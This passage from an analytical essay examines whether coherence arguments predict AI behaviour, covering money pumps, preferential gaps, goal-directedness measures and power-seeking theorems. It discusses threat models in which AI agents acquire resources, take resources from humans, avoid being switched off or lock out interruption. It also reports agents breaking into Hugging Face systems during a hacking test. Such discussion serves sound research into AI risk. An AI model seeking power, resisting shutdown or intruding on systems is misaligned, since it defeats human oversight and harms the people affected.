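Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of these pairs by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can build each of the three pairs from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". All three are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits the policy can be.

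A similar argument applies to the pair we would consider correct. If an agent wants R and plans with p, we can reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair describes an agent that wants the opposite of R and systematically fails to get it, and the description is only a few bits longer.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which such instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the correct pair for a human is far more complex than the three artificial ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

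For the apple machine, all of these readings imply the same bet on choice 101. They diverge if someone replaces its planner with one that makes no errors:

| Reading | What the machine wants | How it plans now | What it would do with a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More apples | Well, with four slips | Always take the larger pile |
| Reversed | Fewer apples | Badly, succeeding four times | Always take the smaller pile |
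| Rational | Exactly the choices it makes | Perfectly | Choose as before |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of each choice it makes | Perfectly backwards | Reverse every choice |
| Goalless | Nothing | Without regard to reward | Anything, since every choice scores 0 |

This is a serious problem for the forecast about advanced AI. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to repair its irrationalities, so to predict what it will do after the repairs, we need to know which parts of its present behaviour are irrational. Someone who watches the fruit trader's loop has to decide whether the machine wants money and pursues it badly or wants to go round the loop. A better planner would end the loop in the first case and run it more efficiently in the second.

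Charity excludes the reversed and anti-rational readings, which make nearly everything the machine does a mistake. But an interpreter who wanted only to attribute as few mistakes as possible would choose the rational reading, on which the machine makes none. To prefer the ordinary reading, she has to assume that a machine is more likely to want apples than to want a particular series of choices that includes four odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that we can't learn them from observation alone. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

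### Scoring a machine as an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) formalizes Dennett's choice between treating something as a mechanism and treating it as an agent. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely a system is to be one or the other, given its behaviour. Suppose we start with even odds, and an object's path across a grid is 100 times more probable on the agent descriptions, taken together, than on the device descriptions. The odds that it is an agent are then 100 to 1. The answer depends on how probable we considered each description beforehand, so two observers who began with different probabilities can watch the same path and disagree.

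Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a system's behaviour with policies that pursue a given utility function to some degree and are otherwise as random as possible. The system's score is the improvement in prediction that the best of these policies offers over guessing at random. If the larger pile always has one more apple than the smaller, the best such policy for the apple machine takes the larger pile 96% of the time. Its score per choice is

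1 + 0.96 log₂ 0.96 + 0.04 log₂ 0.04 ≈ 0.76 bits.

A machine that tossed a coin would score 0 bits per choice, and one that always took the larger pile would score 1. Over 100 choices the apple machine scores 76 bits, close to the 78 we saved by naming its exceptions, not counting the bits needed to state the rule.

When we don't know what a system wants, we can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. We have to choose the set carefully, because if it includes functions that reward particular actions at particular times, any machine that doesn't act at random can get a perfect score. The score also doesn't determine whether an exception should count as an error. And if we allowed for machines that work against their own goals, "wants fewer apples" would score as well as "wants more apples".

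Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) address the problem of errors more directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They give a model a goal, estimate its capabilities using smaller subtasks, and then check how fully it uses those capabilities to pursue the goal. Most of the models they tested did less than their capabilities allowed. Because the researchers set the goal and measure capabilities separately, they can distinguish some failures of ability from failures to pursue the goal. But their method doesn't show what a model would pursue if no one gave it a goal.

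### What each forecast takes for granted

A short description of past behaviour supports a forecast only if the process that produced the behaviour continues. That is a safe assumption for the apple machine's 101st choice, but less safe if someone offers it a pile a thousand times larger than any in its earlier choices.

When we use naturalness to extend a forecast to new cases, we assume that the machine sorts them as we do. We could test this assumption on cases that our categories sort differently from other categories that fit the machine's record equally well, such as a choice between two piles of apples where the pile with fewer apples takes up more space.

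The principle of charity supports forecasts about improved versions of a machine if the interpreter has correctly separated the machine's goals from its errors and the improvements preserve those goals. The designers' training methods are relevant to both conditions, as would be evidence about the machine's internal workings.

Lewis's principles of humanity are the hardest to apply, because they ask what it would be reasonable for someone to want after living a particular life. We have a good idea of what people want after a day without food, since we have been hungry ourselves. We share no such experience with a trading program, so we would need to study how its designers built and trained it before we could say which wants would be reasonable for it.

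## Predicting that an AI will resist exploitation

Grace uses an example to show that whether someone has lost out depends on what they wanted. Suppose someone pays to fly to Paris and a few days later pays to fly home. They are back where they started and several hundred pounds poorer, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend a few days in Paris. If we knew only that they had spent the money and were home again, we couldn't tell whether they had taken a holiday or been caught in a money pump.

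The same problem affects the forecast that an AI will not be exploited. If we infer a machine's preferences only from its trades, and assume that it preferred to make each of them, no trade counts as a loss. The forecast is then true of every machine, including one that repeatedly pays a dealer to swap the same three pieces of fruit in a cycle. To make the forecast testable, we have to choose what to measure losses in before the trading starts.

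### A loss measured beforehand

Money is the obvious choice, and Shah proved a small theorem in 2023 that shows what we gain by making it. Let p(x, y) be the amount a machine holding item x would pay to swap it for item y, with a negative amount if someone would have to pay the machine. Assume that no series of swaps that returns the machine to its original item can cost it money overall. For a round trip through three items, this means that

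p(apple, banana) + p(banana, carrot) + p(carrot, apple) ≤ 0.

If the machine pays for the first two swaps, it must demand payment for the third. Suppose we watch it pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana and another penny to swap the banana for a carrot. We can then predict that it will demand at least two pence to swap the carrot for the apple. If it pays a third penny instead, our assumption was false.

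Shah pointed out that the theorem assumes the machine assigns an amount to every pair of items, which builds in completeness. It also assumes that these amounts don't change over time, so we can't explain the loop by saying that the machine wanted different fruit at different times. And if no one offers the swaps, the machine could violate the condition without losing any money.

The theorem also doesn't establish which machines satisfy its assumption. A charity might build an agent that gives away all its money by the end of the day. We can test the forecast by counting a machine's pennies, but we also need a reason to expect the machine to keep them.

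### Training that grades later outcomes

Yudkowsky offered such a reason in 2026, in a comment on Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and an algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. Yudkowsky argued that if the score depends on later outcomes, this training will penalize strategies that run in circles. He thought natural selection had done something similar to animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they ranked their options. Shah's construction allows for a machine that prefers histories in which it goes round the loop, but Yudkowsky replied that this training would eliminate such a preference.

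A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose the trainers score a machine by adding the money it has left to the value v, in pence, that they place on the fruit it holds. The three swaps in the loop change the score by

v(banana) − v(apple) − 1,

v(carrot) − v(banana) − 1, and

v(apple) − v(carrot) − 1.

These changes in score add up to −3 whatever values the trainers choose, so at least one of the swaps must lower the score. Training can therefore discourage the loop even if no dealer ever takes the machine through all of it.

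However, the result depends on what the trainers score. If a dealer trained the machine and scored it by the number of swaps it made, training would encourage the loop. Even with the first score, the correction may be too weak to matter. If the bad swap costs a penny and comes up once in 10,000 days of trading, it lowers the average daily score by only a ten-thousandth of a penny.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had added a premise. In Byrnes's view, the argument for AI risk has to show first that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and then that a competent enough agent of this kind will behave in the ways that worry people. Coherence belongs to the second step and can't establish the first. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and it could satisfy that desire perfectly without steering towards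 any outcome.

Byrnes accepted that training can supply the first part. Developers already reward language models when a program verifies that the final result is right, for example when code passes its tests. He expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he knew of no proof that they must, and he thought the possibility that they won't is important for making AI safe. He also thought that Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first part in his earlier writings without arguing for it.

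Another commenter objected that "coherence arguments" has always referred to a broad family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training. Byrnes thought people had normally used the term for the second part alone, since the first involves a prediction about what AI developers will do. Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the trainers' choice of score. Unlike someone who knows only that the machine is intelligent, someone who knows that choice has evidence about the machine that doesn't come from watching its trades.

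For an interpretationist, the claim that outcomes matter to an agent is a claim about which attitudes to attribute to it. Scoring a machine on outcomes makes that claim more likely to be true but doesn't guarantee it, because the machine might also score well through habits that happened to work in training.

Yudkowsky also cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this. The incident is good evidence that training can produce systems that carry out long plans. It is weaker evidence that such systems have no exploitable preferences, because a plan to break into a computer can succeed without involving any options the agent ranks in a circle.

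### Students who like funny numbers

Byrnes illustrated the missing premise with a high school stock market game in which the students don't care how much play money they have at the end of the class. They want the prices on the screen to show their favourite numbers, such as 67 and 666. Byrnes said that because these students aren't trying to make a profit, anyone who was would have plenty of huge, obvious opportunities.

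The other commenter replied that such students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded coherently. Suppose a student has $1,000 and repeatedly buys a share for $67 to see the number on the screen, then sells it for $50. She loses $17 each time, so after 55 rounds she can't afford another share. The commenter concluded that markets push towards coherence even if no trader wants to be coherent.

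This is a good reply if someone in the class wants to make money and the teacher doesn't hand out more. If the teacher gives everyone a fresh $1,000 each morning, the funny prices can last all term. And although the student with the empty account can no longer trade, she hasn't acquired coherent preferences about money.

If companies pay for their own AI trading agents' losses, the agents that lose the most will probably disappear. But a company might subsidize an agent that loses money on trades if the agent attracts customers, just as the teacher topped up the accounts. Byrnes himself answered that the comparison with markets leaves the main question open, because people who disagree about AI risk disagree about whether an AI will care almost only about outcomes.

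### Pressure towards coherence

Grace claims, more weakly than Yudkowsky, that an incoherent agent is under some pressure to become more coherent. She describes three possible sources of this pressure. The agent might have a reason to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it might favor greater coherence, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. In each case, something has to detect the loss caused by incoherence and be able to respond to it.

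Grace also guesses where this pressure leads. Suppose a creature will buy a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and has no settled view within that range. Grace thinks it is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to develop a craving for a particular sequence of purchases, or a wish to ride a dolphin. She expects reform to usually leave a creature close to where it started, but with less conflict among its aims. If she is right, we can start from what an AI seems to want now and predict more about the reformed AI than that it will maximize some utility function.

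The pressure may come from people whose preferences differ from the machine's. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI might be perfectly coherent, consistently valuing red balls more on Tuesdays. But you and the AI together have paid $15 for something you could have bought for $13, so you have a reason to change the AI. Here we measure the loss in your money, so we can identify it without knowing anything about the AI's own preferences.

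Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It has not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since most still give the usual incoherent answers to the Allais gambles. She considers this uncertain evidence about machines, because computers have quickly come to do things that took people a very long time, and because people may have faced other pressures, such as the usefulness of hypocrisy to social animals. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. If a machine has nothing like preferences, she thinks coherence arguments may not apply to it, although its makers' preferences and its competitors could still push it in a similar direction.

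### What immunity costs

Bales agrees that developers, competition and AI tools will tend to make advanced systems more competent, and that this will probably make them less exploitable. He doubts they will become completely immune, because immunity may not be worth what it would take to achieve.

He begins with company boards, which face a great deal of commercial pressure and still decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

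| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Each director's ranking is transitive, but the board's preferences are cyclic. A consultant who charged a fee for every change of plan could in principle keep the board switching plans forever.

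Companies still use majority voting, so Bales infers that the danger of exploitation must be small in practice or that voting's benefits must outweigh it. The directors would presumably notice repeated charges. The example therefore shows that competition can leave successful organizations with exploitable preferences, not that they regularly lose money because of them. Bales makes a similar point about democracies, whose preferences may change with each new government.

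He also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because an intelligent creature notices more differences between its options and so has more preferences to keep consistent. If so, more training might make an AI more capable and also give it more ways to be incoherent.

The benefits of immunity are smaller than they look. An AI with circular preferences about rare minerals loses nothing unless someone learns of those preferences, wants to exploit them and has the minerals to trade. Most people who want to exploit an AI could do it in other ways. A fraudster can lie to a perfectly coherent agent, and a better-informed investor can sell it overpriced shares.

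Bales identifies three drawbacks to making preferences coherent. One is that the effort could go towards something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market.

Coherence also takes a lot of computation. An agent that describes the world by 30 yes-or-no facts has to consider about a billion possible states, and with 60 facts there are about a billion billion. Maximizing expected utility over descriptions this detailed is intractable, and behaving exactly as if one did so is no easier. An agent can use coarser descriptions or approximate the right answer, but then it may miss something that matters or make some incoherent choices.

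The last drawback arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it must drop or reverse at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C. This is a problem for Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems will repair their preferences, because any repair to circular preferences can lead to choices that the system currently considers worse.

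Bales therefore thinks we should expect advanced AI to be pushed towards immunity, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to Yudkowsky's guarded prediction that people won't be able to name a large violation of coherence in advance. On this view, a forecaster could be fairly confident that a trading agent will refuse a common scam, but less confident about an unusual series of swaps that no one had a reason to try.

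### A penny to avoid any risk

An AI that was completely immune to exploitation might still not satisfy all four axioms. Bales grants that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson set out in a 2022 book. But Bales says that no one has found a money pump for continuity, the fourth axiom.

He considers an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If there is also an outcome slightly worse than A but still better than B, such as A with a penny less, the agent will pay a penny to have A for certain instead of a gamble with a 10% chance of C. It will pay the same penny however small the chance of C is, even if it is one in a billion.

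Bales calls this foolish-looking behavior quasi-exploitation. The agent's penny buys something it values, the removal of a small chance of a terrible outcome, so the agent doesn't suffer a sure loss.

Bales imagines an advanced AI that cares about wellbeing and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of that outcome. Even so, a person couldn't easily rob it by promising to prevent infinite suffering for £100. The AI would have to consider whether the person was lying and whether there was a better way to spend the money on preventing infinite suffering, which there probably would be.

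Bales suggests that we could drop continuity from the forecast, since mathematicians have worked out models of choice that don't require it, but these models rule out less behaviour. Or we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that no argument about sure losses supports it.

### The egg and the album

Bales accepts that there is a money pump for completeness. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can easily avoid it.

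Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even if it has to pick one of two options, because it can pick arbitrarily without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness because the person finds neither option at least as good as the other, whereas someone who is indifferent finds each at least as good as the other.

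An agent with a gap can lose money. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer these to the album, so it may swap them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer than it started.

Unlike the fruit trader, which prefers each new fruit enough to pay for it, this agent has no preferences that compel it to make either swap. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. It needn't decide that the album is better than the egg, and it can still choose either when it hasn't turned down anything better.

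Thornley also argues that following this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. The policy could require it to take C against its preferences only if B is worse than A and C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and taken A at the start.

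So an AI could be immune to the money pump for completeness and still violate completeness. Since the representation theorem requires completeness, immunity would not show that the AI maximizes expected utility over outcomes such as having the egg or having the album. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they may fail too. But he accepts Shah's theorem, which rules out loops like the fruit trader's.

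Shah thought the doubt about completeness was basically the same as his own earlier point that nothing guarantees that an AI will have preferences. He preferred to say, in plain English, that we need a separate argument that an AI will be goal-directed. A critic who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* said that the essay needed a more compelling case against completeness, and against other arguments from sure losses. That seems to misplace the burden of proof. Thornley only has to show that an AI could have incomplete preferences without being exploited, not that advanced AI will have them. If he shows that, anyone who predicts complete preferences needs another reason.

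There may be other reasons. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has to remember what it has turned down. A program that forgets each customer after the conversation ends could swap the egg and the dollar for the album in one conversation and the album for the egg in the next, losing the dollar. A program with a complete ranking could avoid this loss without remembering anything.

The policy also offers less protection when the agent doesn't know which trades are coming. Thornley says that we can then blame any loss on the agent's ignorance, not on its preferences. That is a fair answer to whether gaps are irrational, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict whether the agent will lose money, because real dealers don't announce all their offers in advance.

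Grace's creature with the red and blue balls may have a gap too. If it is willing to trade in either direction anywhere in its range, a dealer can sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones and buy it back for ten. Grace expected the creature to settle on a single rate of about twelve. On Thornley's account, it could keep its range but refuse to take ten blue balls for a red one it had bought for fifteen. Either response would stop the loss, but a creature with a fixed rate of twelve would never give fifteen blue balls for a red one, while a creature following Thornley's policy still might.

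### Could an interpreter detect a gap?

An observer can't tell from a single choice whether a machine has a preferential gap or is indifferent, because it has to pick something either way. Repeating the choice doesn't help much, since both kinds of machine may pick each option about half the time. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the machine then consistently picks it.

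This is easier with a program than with a person, because engineers can start many copies from the same state. Suppose every machine in the table below prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, except the last, which overlooks a dollar. Each of the first three offers goes to a fresh copy, and the last column describes a copy that receives the album and egg offers in sequence.

| Machine | Gives the egg and a dollar for the egg alone | Gives the egg and a dollar for the album | Gives the album for the egg alone | Makes the last two swaps in sequence |
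|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the album to both | Never | Always | Never | Never |
| Is indifferent between the album and the egg alone | Never | Never | Sometimes | Never |
| Has a gap and no policy | Never | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Has a gap and follows Thornley's policy | Never | Sometimes | Sometimes | Never |
| Is indifferent between the album and the egg, and overlooks a dollar | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

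No single complete and transitive ranking fits both kinds of machine with a gap. A machine that gives the egg and a dollar for the album must rank the album at least as high as the egg and a dollar. If it also gives the album for the egg alone, it must rank the egg at least as high as the album. It would then rank the egg at least as high as the egg and a dollar, which we know it doesn't.

A program might instead pick a favourite at random whenever it starts, so that some copies prefer the album and others the egg. Taken together, these copies could behave much like a machine with a gap and Thornley's policy. To rule this out, we could offer a single copy swaps in both directions, first between the album and the egg with one dollar, and then between the album and the egg with two. A copy with a stable, complete ranking could be indifferent at one of these amounts but not at both. A copy with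 a gap might swap back and forth at both, and Thornley's policy would allow this because the money on offer only increases.

After enough swaps back and forth, "has no preference between the album and the egg, even with up to $500 added to either" would be a shorter description of the machine than a list of changes in its tastes. The gap in its preferences would therefore be a real pattern by Dennett's standard, though an interpreter could still say that its tastes had changed between swaps.

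Attributing a gap in preferences to the machine doesn't clearly violate the principle of charity, since it isn't obviously irrational to have no ranking of a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. An interpreter who insists that rational preferences must be complete can distinguish outcomes by the trades that led to them. She might say that the machine dislikes "the egg, after giving up the egg and a dollar" much more than "the egg", and its preferences over these finer outcomes could then be complete. But she would need to know the machine's policy before she could specify those preferences, and she would expect the same trades as someone who attributed a gap.

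The redescription also wouldn't save the argument that an AI will repair its incomplete preferences to avoid losses. A machine that successfully follows Thornley's policy doesn't lose the dollar, so avoiding losses gives it no reason to change its preferences. An engineer who knows only that the machine will keep its dollar can't predict that adding a dollar to the egg will settle its choice.

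## Predicting that an AI will acquire resources

A machine that no dealer could exploit might still not try to acquire resources. Suppose a machine has ten steps. It can make one widget a step, or spend the first three steps getting a tool and then make three widgets a step. It makes 10 widgets without the tool, or 21 in the seven steps left after getting it.

Two hypothetical machines, a producer and a performer, face this choice. The producer's utility is the number of widgets it has at the end, so it gets the tool. The performer's utility is 1 if it carries out one particular sequence of ten actions, which doesn't include getting the tool, and 0 if it does anything else. The performer leaves the tool alone because getting it would reduce its utility from 1 to 0.

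Both machines satisfy all four axioms, since each gives every outcome a number and ranks gambles by the expected value of that number. No money pump works on either of them, because a series of trades that each raise a machine's expected utility can't leave it with lower expected utility than it started with.

So we can't tell from a machine's coherence whether it will get the tool. The performer is as contrived as any utility function written to fit a chosen course of behaviour, and its lack of interest in resources is fragile. If its sequence left one step free, and someone might come in and interrupt it, the performer would use that step to lock the door. Even the producer makes more widgets by getting the tool only if it has at least five steps, because in n steps it can make n widgets without the tool or 3(n − 3) with it.

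### Twitching and trying to twitch

Omohundro derives resource acquisition from the assumption that a system has goals, not from the axioms alone. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, he begins with "goal-seeking systems" and argues that they will want to improve themselves. He introduces utility functions afterwards, as the form in which self-improving systems will express the goals they already have. In the introduction, he says that a chess machine would acquire resources because of the nature of "goal driven systems". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later paper from his company, Self-Aware Systems, adds that the machine could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. The machine has that reason only if it wants to win at chess, rather than merely making chess moves.

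Shah's twitching robot shows the same difference. A reader of his essay suggested that the robot might be dangerous, because it couldn't twitch if it broke and so might seize resources to avoid breaking down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat. But he had in mind something more like motors connected to a random number generator, which would do nothing to prevent a breakdown.

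Suppose each robot has ten steps, and a worn part will fail after the fourth unless the robot spends one step replacing it. The robot that just twitches does so four times and stops. The robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible replaces the part at the fourth step and twitches nine times in total. An observer could not tell them apart during the first three steps. Shah concluded that the dangers people associate with expected-utility maximizers are dangers of goal-directed systems, and that we might build an AI that we can describe as an expected-utility maximizer but that is not goal-directed.

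Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), thought this overlooked a connection between coherence and goals. He accepts that we can describe anything as maximizing some utility function, but asks when it is a good idea to do so. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world and picks the action that scores highest on a utility function that rewards twitching exactly as the robot does. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. But modelling a system as a maximizer is sometimes the easier way to predict it, as with Dennett's chess computer. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best or shortest way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility. He expects most such systems to seek computing power and to avoid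 being switched off.

This turns the claim that a machine maximizes expected utility into an attribution claim, much like Dennett's, and it distinguishes the two widget machines. "It wants as many widgets as possible" is a short description of the producer that also covers cases we haven't seen. For example, if the tool took eight steps to get, the producer would ignore it, because the two remaining steps would yield only six widgets. The performer would repeat the same ten actions however long the tool took to get, and the shortest description of it is a list of those actions.

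Shah replied that Fernandez's test proves too much, because many people without technical training find it easiest to predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops want things, and they needn't worry about a laptop taking over the world. One answer is that the risk depends on which goals and abilities the best description includes. Someone who says that her laptop wants to install an update doesn't expect it to buy more memory to install the update faster. Another commenter said that, in practice, to find out whether an AI is best modelled as a maximizer, we have to work out much of what it would do, and by then we may already know whether it would deceive us.

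Shah also said that Fernandez's view was compatible with his own. Shah had wanted people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, and Fernandez had done that.

### When resources are worth taking

Once a machine has goals, we still need to know whether more resources would help it achieve them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a theorem about this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They imagine an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to one region, which we can take to be the one where people live. The theorem gives conditions under which every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

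The agent must be able to get back at least as much as it uses in taking the resources, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Most importantly, the resources must make possible a strategy that does strictly better in the other regions than any strategy available without them. If the resources are merely harmless to have, the agent may take them or leave them.

A small version of their own example shows the condition at work. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in region A and doesn't care about region B. It starts with no energy and these bits:

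| Region A | Region B |
|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |

If the agent leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn one of the 0s in A and use the energy to change the other, which gives it two 1s. If it burns two bits in B, it can change both 0s and finish with three 1s. So every optimal plan removes at least one bit from B. But if A had started as 1 1 1, nothing in B could have improved it, so the agent would have had no reason to touch B.

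An agent that cares a little about B may still take resources from it. Suppose the agent values a 1 in B a quarter as much as a 1 in A. If it burns the 0 and one of the 1s in B, it gains an extra 1 in A and loses only a quarter as much value in B. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that the agent takes a region's resources if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region.

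In the widget example, the tool gives the producer a strictly better strategy, making 21 widgets instead of 10, but it doesn't help the performer, whose utility is already at its maximum. The theorem doesn't cover the performer anyway, because it applies only to utilities that depend on how things end up. It also assumes that the agent finds the best available plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is intractable in any realistic setting. They think the model indicates what a powerful system would do if it could figure out how.

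### Desires drawn at random

Because we might not know what an AI wants, many writers on AI risk rely on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many goals that an intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever its goals are. To test this, several authors have imagined drawing an agent's goals at random. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that certain symmetries in an agent's environment are enough to make most optimal policies seek power. Shah co-wrote that paper, so in criticizing coherence arguments, he is not denying that goals can lead to power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

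Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds no general bias towards resources or survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power. Both assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, but their conclusions differ in large part because they count different things as outcomes.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. This favours getting the tool in the widget machine example. Suppose the outcomes are the possible final counts, from 0 to 21, and each is equally likely to be the machine's favourite. The machine can always make fewer widgets than its maximum. If its favourite is between 0 and 10, it can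 make that many with or without the tool, so it tosses a coin to decide whether to get it. If its favourite is between 11 and 21, it needs the tool. It therefore gets the tool with probability ½ × ½ + ½ = 75%.

Gallow argues that we should also let the agent care about how it spends its time. An AI that most wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take over the world. In a single choice between two acts, an agent with random desires of this kind is equally likely to prefer either one. When further choices follow, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later, but this isn't the same as a bias towards resources.

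We can see why by treating each way of using the ten steps as a separate outcome. Suppose the machine can also idle at any step, in only one way. Without the tool it has two options at each of ten steps, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. With the tool it has four options at each of the seven remaining steps, which makes 4⁷ = 16,384. If every sequence is equally likely to be its favourite, it gets the tool about 94% of the time. But if there are ten different ways to idle, there are 11¹⁰ sequences without the tool, or about 26 billion, and only 13⁷ with it, or about 63 million. The machine then gets the tool only about 0.2% of the time, because fetching it takes three steps that could have been used for something else.

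A critic objected that Gallow's models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources, so they can't show that an agent wouldn't acquire them. The widget example does include such an action, and the forecast still depends on how finely we divide the machine's idle time. But the objection has some merit, because if we have reason to think that an AI cares mostly about results (Byrnes's missing premise), we should use outcomes more like Tarsney's.

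Even then, Tarsney shows that we sometimes can't predict which of two positions an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest has expected utilities of 1/3 and 1/2. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it likes, so no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents we know nothing about.

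The forecast is firmer if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any goal would then favour pursuing that power, unless doing so had very serious downsides or the agent could expect to do very well without it. In a world like ours, where no one can hope for that much power and pursuing it is risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random, and Gallow assumes so only for the sake of argument.

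### What coherence adds to a known goal

Suppose we do know that a machine always prefers more widgets to fewer. If it knows about the tool and plans competently, we can predict that it will get the tool, even if its preferences are incoherent. For example, when the numbers are equal, it might prefer red widgets to blue, blue to green and green to red. A dealer could then charge it repeatedly for repainting its widgets, but it would still get the tool because it prefers 21 widgets of any colour to 10.

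Coherence has more to contribute when the tool might not work. Say the machine spends three steps fetching it, it works with probability p, and if it fails the machine makes seven widgets without it. The producer takes the gamble if

21p + 7(1 − p) > 10,

that is, if p is above 3/14, or about 21%. A machine whose only aim is to have at least ten widgets would refuse unless the tool were certain to work. One that needed at least fifteen would accept at any chance above zero. All three are coherent, so the axioms don't tell us how much risk a machine will run to get resources.

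They do connect its answer in one case to its answers in others. Suppose we have seen a machine turn down the tool at even odds and settle for ten widgets. It then learns that a flood has a 50% chance of destroying everything it makes, whichever plan it follows. If it satisfies independence, it will turn down the tool again, because the flood affects both plans equally. A machine that chose as most people do between the Allais gambles might go and get the tool, now that ten widgets are no longer certain.

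## Tests of coherence in current language models

We can test whether a machine satisfies independence, or any other axiom, by describing outcomes in advance and then observing which ones it chooses. Language models are convenient to test because an experimenter can describe an outcome in a sentence, offer a choice between two outcomes and repeat the question thousands of times. This method does not guarantee that the model's choices will be coherent.

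### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed language models two outcomes at a time and made them choose one. Their list contained 510 outcomes in 30 categories, including global politics, religion and self-preservation. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices.

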